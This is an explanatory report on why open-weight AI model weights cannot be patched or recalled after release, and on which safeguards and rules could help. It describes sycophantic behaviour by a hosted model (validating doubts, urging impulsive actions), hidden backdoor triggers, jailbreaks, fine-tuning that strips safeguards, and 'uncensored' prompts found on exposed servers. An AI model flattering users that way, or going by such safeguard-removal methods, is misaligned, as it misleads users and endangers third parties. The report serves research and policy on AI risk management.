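# Why released AI model weights cannot be patched or recalled, and what rules could follow

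## How patching works and why published weights escape it

An AI model like the ones behind ChatGPT consists mostly of numbers called weights, often billions of them. Training adjusts the weights using many examples, and once training stops, they determine what the model does with any text a user gives it. Anyone with the weights file and a suitable computer can run the model.

Developers supply models in two main ways. A hosted model runs only on machines its developer controls. Users send text over the internet and get text back, without access to the weights. Anthropic's Claude models are hosted. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, usually from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face that stores and distributes them. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are open-weight models. A deployer is a person or organisation that runs a model, for its own purposes or for customers.

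People who download weights can also change them. They can fine-tune a model (train it further on new examples), merge it with another, or compress it by storing the numbers at lower precision. The US telecommunications agency NTIA noted in *Background*, a chapter of its 2024 report on open weights, that such changes typically take far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. Other people can then modify these derivatives again. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes supply chains with many stages of modification and redistribution, often across several jurisdictions. If someone found a fault, the developer would have to reach everyone who holds a version of the model, including many people who have never dealt with the developer.

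### The steps of a patch

*Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US standards agency NIST, defines patching as applying a change to installed software that corrects a problem or adds a capability. The guide divides the work more finely, but the basic sequence is that someone finds the fault, the maker writes a fix, a channel delivers it, the holder installs it, and the old version goes out of use. If any of these steps doesn't happen, the fault remains.

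Open-weight models do fairly well at the finding stage. Outsiders can test the model however they like and look inside it. *Public Safety*, another chapter of the same NTIA report, lists this scrutiny among the benefits of release. However, the developer can no longer see how the model is used. A host can watch for misuse and read complaints, but nobody can do that centrally for downloaded copies.

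Writing a fix is hard for any large model, hosted or open. Most software patches change a few lines of code, but in a language model there is no clear link between particular weights and particular behaviour, as Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Open Be Too Open?*. Light repairs, such as more fine-tuning or "unlearning" (training meant to erase specific knowledge), are unreliable and sometimes leave the fault in place but better hidden. In their view, only retraining from scratch gives certainty, and developers are unlikely to pay for that each time a fault turns up. A host can work around the problem by going back to an earlier version or putting a filter between the model and the user, and the user cannot undo either. A developer can also publish a filter alongside open weights, but whoever runs the weights can switch it off.

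Fixes are much harder to deliver to copies of open weights than to ordinary software or hosted models. Software makers update installed copies through app stores, package managers and automatic updaters. A host hardly needs a delivery channel because it controls every copy. Open weights have no established channel, and someone running a model offline may never learn that a corrected version is out.

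The holder then decides whether and when to install the update. Users of ordinary software also delay patches, sometimes for good reasons, such as waiting for a scheduled outage, testing the patch, or getting a certification the law requires. Holders of open weights may also have fine-tuned the model, in which case a corrected original is of little use to them until they repeat the fine-tuning, and the update may break whatever they built around the old version.

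The last step in patching, which is easy to overlook, is making sure the patch stays in place. Souppaya and Scarfone advise organisations to keep checking, because a user may uninstall the patch or restore an unpatched version from a backup. A host that replaces a model can stop running the old version so that no customer can use it. But when the developer of an open-weight model publishes a corrected file, the earlier file still works on every machine that has it.

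Software can end up in much the same position when a vendor drops support for a product and stops issuing patches. One remedy in the NIST guide is to switch to a hosted service, so that the vendor takes over the patching. Open weights have no channel for delivering fixes and no way to retire the old version from the moment they are released, even if the developer is still willing to write fixes.

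### Two hosted models and one downloaded model

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosts in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, and by Sunday user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a host places ahead of every conversation, to limit the worst of this behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The release and reversal together took less than a week, and users had to do nothing. OpenAI also avoided the hardest step, repairing the faulty update, because it still had the older model.

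The second case involved a government order. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the country (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, and the company published its notice of the shutdown the same day. It objected to "recalling a commercial model" over one narrow jailbreak, a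 way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. Because customers had no copies to collect, Anthropic only had to stop answering their requests.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also raised more false alarms on routine coding work. Users who wanted to keep the bypass could not remove the classifier, because it ran on machines they did not control.

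Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Kimi K2.7 comes from a family of models whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot publishes. The order could therefore shut down Fable 5 worldwide in an evening, but it could not affect downloaded copies of Kimi K2.7.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) announced gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 under a permissive licence. Anyone can download the weights from Hugging Face and run them on their own or rented machines. Casper and colleagues, who compare this release with the GPT-4o reversal, put its downloads at more than 3 million a month. One holder may download the same files many times, so the figure is not a count of users, but it gives an idea of how many places a correction would have to reach. They report no fault that made OpenAI want to recall the model, but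 argue that it would have had no way to do so.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the models for harm, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access. To test this risk before release, the company itself fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for biological and cyber misuse. It concluded that even this version did not reach its threshold for "High" capability.

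Users can benefit from a model that nobody can take back. Fable 5's customers lost it without warning in a dispute that didn't involve them. Holders of gpt-oss-120b don't run this risk, and Zingg and colleagues count this independence as a real benefit of open weights. Holders have it because the developer doesn't control their copies, which is also why the developer can't patch them.

### Defects and misuse capabilities

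So far, "fault" has meant both defects and misuse capabilities. A defect hurts the model's holder or users, and the holder would want it fixed. A misuse capability is something harmful the model can do that a malicious holder wants to keep. NTIA made nearly the same distinction when it observed that harms from a vulnerability the deployer does not want are easier to prevent than harms the deployer intends.

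A programmer who relies on a model that suggests insecure code ends up with software that attackers can break into, and would install a better version of the model if one were available. The flaw is a defect whatever its origin, because the programmer wants it gone. That includes sabotage, such as the case Zingg and colleagues imagine, in which an engineer at the company developing the model slips poisoned examples into the training data so that the model writes vulnerable code more often. Wanting a fix does not guarantee that anyone installs it, particularly if the people who suffer are the programmer's customers.

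Whether a hidden backdoor counts as a defect or a misuse capability depends on who holds the copy. A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger phrase appears in its input, then does what the attacker intended. For an unsuspecting downloader, who would want the backdoor removed, it is a defect, but one that is hard to find. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a simple check that repeatedly feeds the model's output back in as its next input, so that the text drifts towards whatever the model saw in fine-tuning. On six backdoored models, a single starting prompt exposed the problem only 19.2% of the time, though several prompts together did much better. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a method that reads the weights without running the model. It recovered part of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14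 ordinary backdoors, on two models that are tiny by current standards. Holders may soon be able to find backdoors that they cannot find today. But the person who planted the backdoor also has a copy, and so might a deployer who knowingly serves it to customers. For them, the backdoor is a misuse capability.

The clearest example of a misuse capability is help with making a weapon. Suppose a model's safeguards fail and someone uses it to learn how to make a biological weapon. The victims have nothing to patch because they never ran the model, and the attacker has good reason to keep the version that works. Zingg and colleagues contrast this with ordinary software, where a vulnerability mostly endangers whoever runs the program and each installed patch removes a target. A well-meaning user who updates the model protects nobody from the weapon, since that user was never going to build it.

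Suppose a perfect update channel told every holder about every fix and installed it at a click, and 99 in 100 of a million holders accepted. That would remove nearly all of the exposure to insecure code. It might remove almost none of the exposure from weapon help, because anyone who wanted that help would be among the 10,000 who refused the fix.

The update channel would do limited good. Many people use open-weight models through an inference host, a company that runs them on its own machines for paying customers. If that company installs the fix, any customer who wants to misuse the model loses the capability, just as Fable 5's users lost the bypass, but someone with their own copy keeps it. Making the updates compulsory would not help much either. A software maker can build a program that won't start until the user patches it, but weights are data, and a holder can load them into any compatible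 program on a machine with no internet connection. To force an update on that holder, the developer would need to control the machine, as it does when it hosts the model itself.

### What exactly is permanent

Release is irreversible in the sense that the developer cannot regain control of the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations, states that once weights are available for download, there is no way to roll back all existing copies. It adds that hosts can roll out fixes universally, while developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that anyone adopts theirs. Copies can persist indefinitely, but only if people keep them.

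Access to released weights can still be reduced a good deal. Bengio and colleagues regard removal from large platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still find stored or re-hosted copies. NTIA pointed out that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. Takedown requests can be sent to the operators of those centres, but there is no equivalent operator to contact when a small model runs on someone's laptop.

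The models people use also change, mostly because they move to better ones. This somewhat eases concern about defects, since an abandoned copy harms nobody, but it helps less with misuse capabilities, because a single copy held by a malicious user may be enough to cause harm.

The relative danger of a released model can also rise or fall. An unmodified copy will have the same capabilities in five years, but the world around it will have changed. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. At that pace, dangerous help that only one open-weight model can give at its release may soon be available from several, and the old copy then adds little to the total danger. But people who hold the weights can also make a model more dangerous. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security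 told NTIA that less than a month after the release of Evo, a model trained on DNA, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. Researchers use those viruses in gene therapy, so this was hardly an attack, but it overrode the developer's choices about what the model should be able to do.

Such comparisons usually use marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what would exist without it. This measure has a drawback when nobody can withdraw earlier releases, because each new model may add only a little risk beyond the models already out. Bengio and colleagues warn that these small increases can compound into a large one.

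## Fixes issued after release and safeguards built in before it

A developer that learns of a fault in weights it has released can still publish a fix, such as corrected weights, a small add-on that changes the model's behaviour, a filter model that screens inputs and outputs, or new instructions to place before every conversation. Each fix affects a copy only once somebody installs it, and some work better than others on models derived from the faulty one.

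| Fix | What it changes | Who has to act | Does it work on derivatives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected weights | The model itself | Every holder, by replacing the old file | Not directly: the derivative's maker has to redo the customisation or transfer it |
| Small add-on | The model's behaviour, through a small extra file | Whoever runs the model | Sometimes, within one family of models |
| Filter model | Nothing in the model; it blocks some requests or answers | Whoever runs the model | Usually, because it only reads text |
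| New instructions | Nothing in the model; only the text it starts from | Whoever runs the model | Anyone can add them, but the effect varies |

Models fine-tuned from a base model, called derivatives, inherit its faults. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that hostile prompts developed on a base model work better on its derivatives than prompts developed on unrelated models do. Correcting the base model doesn't correct its derivatives, because each one is a separate file. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn that when many applications rely on a few base models, one unresolved flaw can make all those applications fail in related ways.

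### Carrying corrected weights over to derivatives

Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned a model on its own records, and the developer then publishes a corrected version of the original model. The hospital could repeat the fine-tuning if it still has the data, the money and someone who knows how it was done the first time. It could also try a shortcut that *PortLLM* (2024) proposed, which is to save the changes that fine-tuning made to the old model and add them to the new one.

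Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested this on several families of open-weight models. They subtract the old base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights, number by number, and add the difference to the new base model:

new derivative ≈ new base + (old derivative − old base)

The same sum equals the old derivative plus (new base − old base), so moving the hospital's customisation onto the corrected model gives the same result as applying the developer's correction to the hospital's model. In principle, the developer could publish only the correction, and the maker of each derivative could add it.

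The shortcut can work well. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 on Turkish and added the resulting weight changes to Llama 3.1. Without further training, Llama 3.1's score on a Turkish knowledge test rose from 27.7 to 43.2, as high as the fine-tuned Llama 3.0's. The method brought no gain for Sinhala, because Llama 3.1 was already better than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0.

Transferring changes works much better when the two versions are close. The same researchers took five snapshots of a model called OLMo 2 at different points in its training, fine-tuned each on mathematics, and transferred the changes between them. The last snapshot alone scored 65.5% on a set of school maths problems. Adding the changes from the snapshot just before it raised the score to 77.1%, slightly higher than fine-tuning it directly did. Adding the changes from the earliest snapshot lowered the score to 19.6%.

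A lightly corrected model would probably be close enough to the original for this to work, but one retrained from scratch probably would not. Retraining is the only repair that Zingg and colleagues regard as certain, so the most reliable fix may also be the hardest to pass on. These experiments also tested skills such as maths and Turkish, not whether a fault had gone. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025), which presents another way of moving fine-tuning between versions, urges people who use such methods to keep checking for biases and errors, and the hospital would have to run those checks itself.

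### Small patches

A developer can publish a small file that loads alongside a model's weights instead of replacing them. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) made one such file for a whole family of derivatives, to repair a common side effect of fine-tuning, the unintended weakening of a model's safeguards. Their method compares the original model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts and turns the difference into the file. For models of one to two billion weights, the calculation took a minute or two on a single graphics processor. Anyone who runs a derivative of the same original can load the file or remove it.

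The researchers tested the add-on on eight models related to the official chat version of Llama-3.2-1B, most of them fine-tunes that third parties had posted on Hugging Face. The official version scored 55.8 out of 100 for safety, while the related models averaged 50.9 without the add-on and 59.3 with it. Across the four measures (safety, resistance to cyber misuse, willingness to answer harmless questions and general ability), the add-on recovered only about 55% of what the related models had lost relative to the official version, and three of the eight got worse overall. On derivatives of a much larger model, with 27 billion weights, safety rose by 5.6 points, but the models refused more harmless requests and the overall average fell slightly.

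The scores are also noisy. Three AI models judged the answers, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. Relying on just one judge could, for some of the judges, turn an apparent improvement in safety into a decline. The study gives stronger evidence that one patch can be loaded across a family of models than that the patch makes them much safer. Han and Takahashi also warn that people could misuse the add-on to weaken safeguards, and they suggest releasing such files in stages after a review. Restricting release in this way is hard to reconcile with the need for a patch to reach as many holders as possible.

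*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch that a vendor trains and a customer applies. The patch is 50 "virtual tokens", strings of numbers that go before the user's text and act like an instruction that can't be put into words. The vendor trains them so that the faulty model imitates a safer one. For Llama-2-7B, the patch adds 0.003% to the number of weights. It cut a measure of toxic output by 69%, compared with 73% for a conventional add-on about 200 times the size. A written instruction to give safe responses reduced toxic output much less, which suggests that new instructions are the weakest of the four fixes as well as the cheapest.

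Combining patches was difficult. A patch against toxicity cut Llama-2-7B's toxic rate on a set of deliberately provocative prompts from 100% to 43%, but when the researchers averaged it with a patch against gender bias, the rate went back to 100%. Their best compromise was a single patch trained on one problem and then on the other, with examples of the first mixed in, which gave a toxic rate of 58%. The vendor may therefore have to rebuild the whole patch each time a new fault turns up, whereas someone who maintains ordinary software can usually install a new fix on top of the last one. Arif and colleagues also trained each patch for a particular model, so the maker of a derivative would at least need to test the patch again.

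### How holders learn about a flaw

A holder has to know that a model needs a fix before installing one. Software security depends heavily on public lists of known vulnerabilities. For AI models, the closest equivalent is Insights DB, a database that the security company Protect AI runs and Hugging Face has integrated into its site. By April 2025 it held the results of 4 million scans across 1.4 million model repositories.

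*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) found that 3,757 (22.1%) of the 16,977 models the database listed as unsafe in January 2026 were mentioned in public code on GitHub, across more than 5,000 projects. It also found 419 models fine-tuned from flagged ones and more than 1,200 applications on Hugging Face that referred to them. One small model for judging the sentiment of a text had over 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 projects, even though the database warned that loading its file could run an attacker's code. People had fine-tuned 24 other models from it, some of which kept the unsafe file format.

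Many projects referenced the flagged models even though the warnings were public. Nguyen and colleagues examined how the code used these models and found no pattern of developers checking where a model came from or making it safe before loading it. However, a reference in code does not prove that anyone still runs the model, and a flagged model may not contain an actual attack.

The database also covers only files that can run hidden code when loaded, tampering with a model's architecture, and unsafe operations while the model runs. A model that suggests insecure code, or one whose safeguards fail, could pass all of these checks. So far, there are mostly recommendations for dealing with faults in behaviour. Casper and colleagues list incident reporting among the non-technical measures for managing open-weight models. According to Tse and colleagues, the Chinese standards committee TC260 wants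 developers and open-source communities to work together on rules for disclosing risks.

Even a good register would help only people who know which model theirs descends from. Nguyen and colleagues traced derivatives using the labels in each model's Hugging Face entry that name its base model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees* tries to infer parentage from the probabilities that the models themselves assign to the data used in fine-tuning. One use would be to check whether a contractor built on the base model it named.

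Publishing a flaw can also do harm. Researchers who find a software vulnerability often tell the maker privately and wait for a patch before they publish. This works because the danger falls as people install the patch. Publishing a defect in an open-weight model helps people who have copies even without a patch, since they can add a filter or stop using the model. But if the flaw lets people get help with weapons, old copies will keep working however long the researcher waits, so waiting never makes the details safe to publish. A public register therefore makes much more sense for defects than for misuse capabilities.

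### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A malicious holder of the weights will ignore any later fix, so the developer has to rely on safeguards built into the weights before release. Many developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often remove such safeguards cheaply. Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that are harder to undo, such as keeping the model from learning the dangerous material at all.

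In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch to test this. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers compiled a list of keywords from 24,453 documents on biology with possible weapons uses. More than 90% of the training documents passed the keyword check. The strictest version of the filter dropped all the rest. A milder version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that contained the keywords. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

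To avoid working with real weapons information, the researchers tested the models on related but fairly harmless biology. On the harder of two question formats, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on tests of general ability did not noticeably drop. The filtering remained effective when the researchers tried to teach the missing material back, with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. They report that earlier safeguards added after the main training had failed within a few hundred steps at most, and often much sooner.

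Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge to the filtered models either. The same training quickly undid "circuit breaking", a method that scrambles a finished model's internal handling of dangerous text. Derivatives therefore benefit from filtering, because whatever a developer leaves out of the training data will probably be missing from the hospital's version too, without anyone having to install a patch.

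Filtering offers little protection, however, when someone gives the model the information while it is running. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing each answer. The filtered models then did well, much like the unfiltered one. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself. The researchers reply that the user could run the search too, so the model adds little. That is fairly convincing when a search turns up the fact directly, but less so when the user needs help understanding it. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the supplied passages, though no combination of defences withstood every attack.

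O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of training. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the computing cost at about $200. The experiment showed that this much training did not restore the knowledge, but it didn't show how much would. The researchers expect the training text to be harder to get than the computing power. Theirs came from a set of biology, chemistry and cyber material that, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous text might take more expertise. They also say that nobody yet understands how the effort put into such a dataset relates to how well it works.

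How resistance changes with model size is also unknown. The models in the study were small and had no training as chatbots, and the forum post's author knew of no rigorous work on larger ones.

Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training text. Attempts to prevent toxic language this way have gone less well, perhaps because a model doesn't need specific facts to produce abuse. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills. The developer must also decide before training what to leave out. If a danger becomes apparent a year after release, the knowledge behind it may already be in every copy.

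How thoroughly the developer filters probably matters too. OpenAI removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model whose biology data had not been cut in this way. The two performed about equally well on general tests and in biology. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving some datasets is much milder than dropping every document the keywords catch, and the two models may differ in other ways. But a deployer can learn very little from a developer's statement that it filtered its data unless the developer also says what it removed and how much.

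### Training models to resist tampering

Another approach modifies a finished model to make its safeguards hard to undo. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method called TAR, which first uses unlearning to disrupt the model's internal handling of dangerous text. It then simulates attempts to restore the dangerous knowledge and adjusts the weights so that those attempts fail. The paper tested the safeguard against 28 attacks and reported that it could withstand up to 5,000 steps of further training. A related method, RepNoise, pushes the model's internal representation of harmful material towards random noise. Its developers reported that a treated model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after further training on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

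Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated these tests. For RepNoise they used the same released model, code, data and settings as its developers. They changed only the order of the training examples, which the original test had kept fixed and they shuffled differently in each of five runs. Shuffling alone could make the defence fail, and the same was true of TAR. Small changes to the training software, the settings or the wording of the test questions also gave very different results.

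Qi and colleagues also found problems with what the tests measured. Models that had supposedly unlearned something often still held it in a form that was easy to recover. On a widely used set of questions about weapons-related knowledge, a model's score sometimes had little to do with whether the knowledge was gone. A year later, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology part of the same set, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

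Despite both sets of results, these methods may still make attacks harder in some cases, as Qi and colleagues accept. They advise making narrower claims, as safe makers do. A "TL-15" rating means only that a safe has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could likewise state which attacks a safeguard withstood, and for how long. The comparison slightly flatters models, because a burglar usually has to finish before somebody comes, while a person with a copy of the weights can keep trying for years and start again from a fresh copy after each failure.

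Work from 2026 has done more to improve tests of these defences than to settle whether they last. *TamperTest* measures a model throughout an attempt to retrain it, whereas earlier tests often measured only the start and the end. It combines the measurements into a single score for comparing models, and it revealed ways existing defences fail. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that developers should measure more than resistance to retraining, because someone running a model on their own machine may have easier ways around its safeguards that leave the weights unchanged. A safeguard could therefore score well on a retraining test and still fail in practice.

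### Testing the worst case before release

Safeguards may fail and released weights can't be recalled, but a developer can at least find out before release what the model could do if misused. Testing the model with its safeguards on doesn't reveal this, because a refusal shows only that the safeguards are working. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer.

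The misuse test that OpenAI summarised in its model card therefore used a version of gpt-oss-120b without refusals. Wallace and colleagues, who ran the test, tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained the model further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

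They compared the results with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" threshold for biological and cyber risk. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than a leading open-weight model of the time, DeepSeek R1, when R1 had a browser. The hacking training made little difference. In simulated computer networks, none of the models completed an attack without hints.

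Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. Their estimate of the added capability may be too high, because they didn't give rival open-weight models the same extra training. But gpt-oss itself may be able to do more than their tests showed, because their training data was limited and their tools were fairly basic. They also note that teaching the model the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have made it more capable.

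The test also dates from August 2025, and people who hold the weights can use training methods, data and software that didn't exist then. A host can repeat a worst-case test each year and restrict the model if the result gets worse, but the developer of an open-weight model who repeats the test can only warn people about the result. So it makes sense to leave a wide margin between the model's test result and the level that would be unacceptable.

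OpenAI's test seems to have been unusual. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), published shortly before it, found no sign in public disclosures that leading open-weight developers were thoroughly testing what their models could do without safeguards. Meta, for instance, generally gave no figures for the dangerous capabilities of its Llama models. The toolkit lets outsiders test a model with and without its safeguards, but usually only after the weights are public.

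## How copies spread, stay in use and survive takedowns

A released model usually starts out as a set of files on the developer's page at a hub. Copies soon appear on pages that other people control. Some are exact duplicates, called mirrors, and others are compressed or fine-tuned derivatives. Anyone can download any of them to a private disk and pass them on.

Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, are still available even though the Hugging Face page where the company Runway uploaded it is gone. Comfy Org's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* offers a 4.27 GB file and a converted version half that size. According to Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, a copy of that archive, the larger file is identical to the one Runway uploaded. Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* (2024) is a duplicate that one user made of another user's mirror on 29 August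 2024, and Hugging Face's *sd-1.5* is a duplicate of that duplicate.

A hub can find exact duplicates by comparing hashes, short codes that software computes from a file's contents. Converting or fine-tuning a model changes the hash, so finding those versions depends on names and labels. In *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) counted derivatives this way and warned that they may have missed some because people label their models inconsistently.

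Many people download models without visiting the developer's page. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that three organisations, which mainly convert other developers' models into more convenient formats, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads on Hugging Face. If a developer corrected or deleted the original, people who rely on these organisations would keep getting the old version until the organisations updated or removed their copies.

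| Where the copy is | Who can count it | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's page on a hub | The hub, though only as downloads | The developer or the hub |
| A mirror on a hub | The hub, by comparing hashes | The uploader or the hub |
| A compressed version or other derivative on a hub | The hub, if the uploader labelled it properly | The uploader or the hub |
| An inference host's machines | The inference host | The inference host |
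| A private disk | Only the holder | Only the holder |

Many downloads are also of models small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, so a takedown request to a data centre would not stop people from using those copies. According to Longpre and colleagues, half of the downloads in 2025 were of models with about 406 million weights or fewer.

### How fast attention moves on

People turn to new models quickly. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (Jones, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared lists of the 1,000 most downloaded models at four dates between June 2022 and April 2024. About half the list changed each time, and 2,535 different models appeared in total. The equivalent lists for NPM, a large library of JavaScript software, contained only 1,127 different packages.

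However, a model can leave the top 1,000 because others overtake it, even if its own downloads hold steady. Many models also came back after dropping out, which was much rarer on NPM. The four Hugging Face lists came from different data collections, so some of the movement may reflect differences in how researchers gathered the data. The figures are also more than two years old.

Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, used its internal logs to reconstruct weekly downloads over a longer period, from June 2020 to August 2025. Their data cover 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60% of downloads. By 2025 their share was marginal, and two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Qwen, had 14% of the most recent year's downloads.

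In the raw figures, models from before 2023 still received a disproportionate number of downloads. The researchers attributed this to outdated software that keeps fetching old models automatically. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads a small model called OPT-125M as part of its automated tests, although hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. For most of these trends, the researchers therefore counted a download only if the model was less than a year old.

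This probably gives a better picture of what people are choosing, but it leaves out downloads of old models, so it can't show how long people keep using them. Some of the automatic downloads may matter too, because a defect could remain for years in a forgotten program that loads an old model every morning if nobody is there to update it.

Bhandari and colleagues looked at how many derivatives people make from a base model over time. They borrowed a formula that describes how scientific papers collect citations:

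total derivatives after *t* months = e^(λ·Φ((ln *t* − μ)/σ)) − 1

Φ is a standard S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. For each model, μ sets how soon interest takes off, σ sets how long it lasts, and λ sets how attractive the model is compared with others. As time passes, Φ approaches 1 and the total levels off at e^λ − 1. The formula fitted most models reasonably well, which suggests that people make most derivatives in an early burst. For a minority of models with sudden jumps in popularity, it gave implausibly large or small values.

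The total in this formula can only rise or level off, because it counts the derivatives people have made, including any they have since abandoned.

Activity is also concentrated in very few models. Bhandari and colleagues found that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of derivatives, and 249 of 714,018 models accounted for 80% of downloads. The list of models to watch in order to track the most copied ones would therefore be fairly short. But a fault in any of those models would spread a long way before people lost interest in the model.

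### Why downloads measure neither copies nor use

Download counts don't show how many copies of a model are in use or how widely. They include repeat downloads, models that people downloaded out of curiosity and never ran, and copies that people later deleted without telling the hub. But a company may download a file once and copy it to a thousand servers, and an inference host could serve a million customers from a single download.

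Different ways of counting can also give very different numbers. Bhandari and colleagues used 20 days of figures for DeepSeek-R1 to predict that it would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day and found 2.2 billion for all of Hugging Face over five years. One model is unlikely to have reached more than half that total in under three months, so either the forecast was badly off or the raw figures contained many repeats.

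The download history also has gaps. Hugging Face publishes each model's downloads only for the past 30 days, and Longpre and colleagues included only models that were still public when they collected their data. If a developer had deleted a model's page by then, the study has none of its history, so the study is a poor guide to what happens after takedowns.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that downloads are at best a proxy, though they argue that their cleaned-up figures provide by far the most reliable one available. That seems right for comparing new models, but finding out how long old copies stay in use requires looking at the machines that run them.

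### Machines that anyone can reach

*Silent Brothers* reports on a search for exposed machines running Ollama, a free program for using open-weight models on one's own computer. Normally only that computer can reach Ollama, but changing a single setting opens it to the whole internet. SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, ran the search with Censys, which maps devices connected to the internet. Over 293 days, they recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 exposed machines in 130 countries.

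A small group of machines accounted for most of the activity. About 13% of them, some 23,000, appeared more than 100 times each and produced nearly 76% of the observations. Another 36% appeared only once and produced less than 1%. Some 5,000 of the more capable machines were available 87% of the time on average, which suggests ongoing services more than experiments.

The owners were scattered across more than 4,000 networks, but they mostly ran the same few models. Meta's Llama was the most common, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2, whether the researchers counted observations, machines or the days on which each machine appeared. 40,694 machines had both Llama and Qwen2. Most of the models were compressed. 72% used formats that store each weight in about 4 bits, while 19% used 16-bit formats. One 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, was on 48% of machines. SentinelLABS warns that a flaw in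 how such models process certain text could therefore affect a large share of these machines at once.

More than 48% of the machines advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other software as well as write text. An outsider who can send instructions to such a model may be able to reach the owner's files or accounts through it, though the figure doesn't show how many owners had actually connected the model to anything valuable. The scan also found at least 201 machines, about one in 900, with a standard "uncensored" prompt that tells the model to drop its safeguards. The researchers could only see prompts that the machines revealed.

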